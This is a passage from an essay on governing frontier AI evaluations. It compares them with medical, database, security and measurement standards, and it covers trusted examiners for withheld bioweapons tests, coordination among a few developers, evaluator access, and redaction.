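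### Tests too dangerous to publish

CONSORT and the database council both rely on disclosure. A biological weapons evaluation can't rely on it in the same way, because publishing the full set of questions and correct answers might help someone build such a weapon.

Database vendors policed one another by reading each other's reports, which was one of the best enforcement methods in the ten cases. But an AI developer can't easily find errors in a rival's biological tests if neither company will show the other its questions.

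Trusted examiners are the remedy that carries over best to AI. The FDA can assess a company's unpublished trial data, and NIST now runs models on private data in its closed environment. STREAM lets an independent body vouch for details that a developer leaves out. RAND studied seven sets of security rules in American industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, and found that both federal agencies and industry consortia acted as overseers. So the examiner doesn't have to be a government body, though an industry body would need to convince outsiders that it was willing to embarrass its members.

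The Orange Book shows the risks of letting only a few laboratories see the secret material. Those laboratories may become slow and expensive, and no outsider can spot their mistakes. Having a second examiner repeat a sample of the tests would help, but it would add some cost and some risk of a leak.

Secrecy does help a test stay useful for longer. Timmermans and Epstein describe the reference cells that laboratories once used to maintain the standard volt. Technicians carried the cells by hand and kept them in temperature-controlled oil baths, but every measurement disturbed them slightly, so they stayed most accurate when hardly used. Withheld test questions also become less reliable with use, because a developer learns a little about the test each time it sees a score. Examiners who want the questions to last have to limit how often they use them.

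### A handful of developers

Frontier AI has few developers, which could make agreement easier than it would be among 600 journals. The leaders of five AI companies could meet in one room. According to Timmermans and Epstein, early American electrical companies standardised quickly because relatively few of them competed, while the fragmented chemical industry standardised only after mergers.

But a small group also gives each member less to gain from the others' participation. In the threshold model, a developer with four competitors gains at most four units of benefit if they all join. If it needs ten units to justify adopting the method, at least six must come from a gatekeeper or the method's own value. These numbers are invented, and a direct comparison with one major rival may be worth far more than one with a minor laboratory. Still, it would be risky to rely on imitation to spread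 the method among five companies.

The developers also control the systems being tested, so even government testers often have to negotiate for access. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), Microsoft announced agreements that let the American and British institutes help test its frontier models and safeguards.

Redaction is a related problem. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was roughly doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted material relevant to whether progress could keep accelerating. Some of it may have been commercially sensitive, but readers cannot check.

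AI evaluators could copy the medical editors and jointly refuse to work without adequate access and the right to publish. This threat would be weaker than the editors', because a developer can sell its model without an outside evaluation, while a researcher needs a journal to publish a paper. It would be much stronger if large customers, insurers or the law required an evaluation by evaluators who had committed to those terms.

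Aviation and medicine solved the access problem by giving a regulator power over sales. The same approach would work for a model a developer wants to sell, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months without selling it. A rule that applies only at release would not cover that period, however good the tests were.
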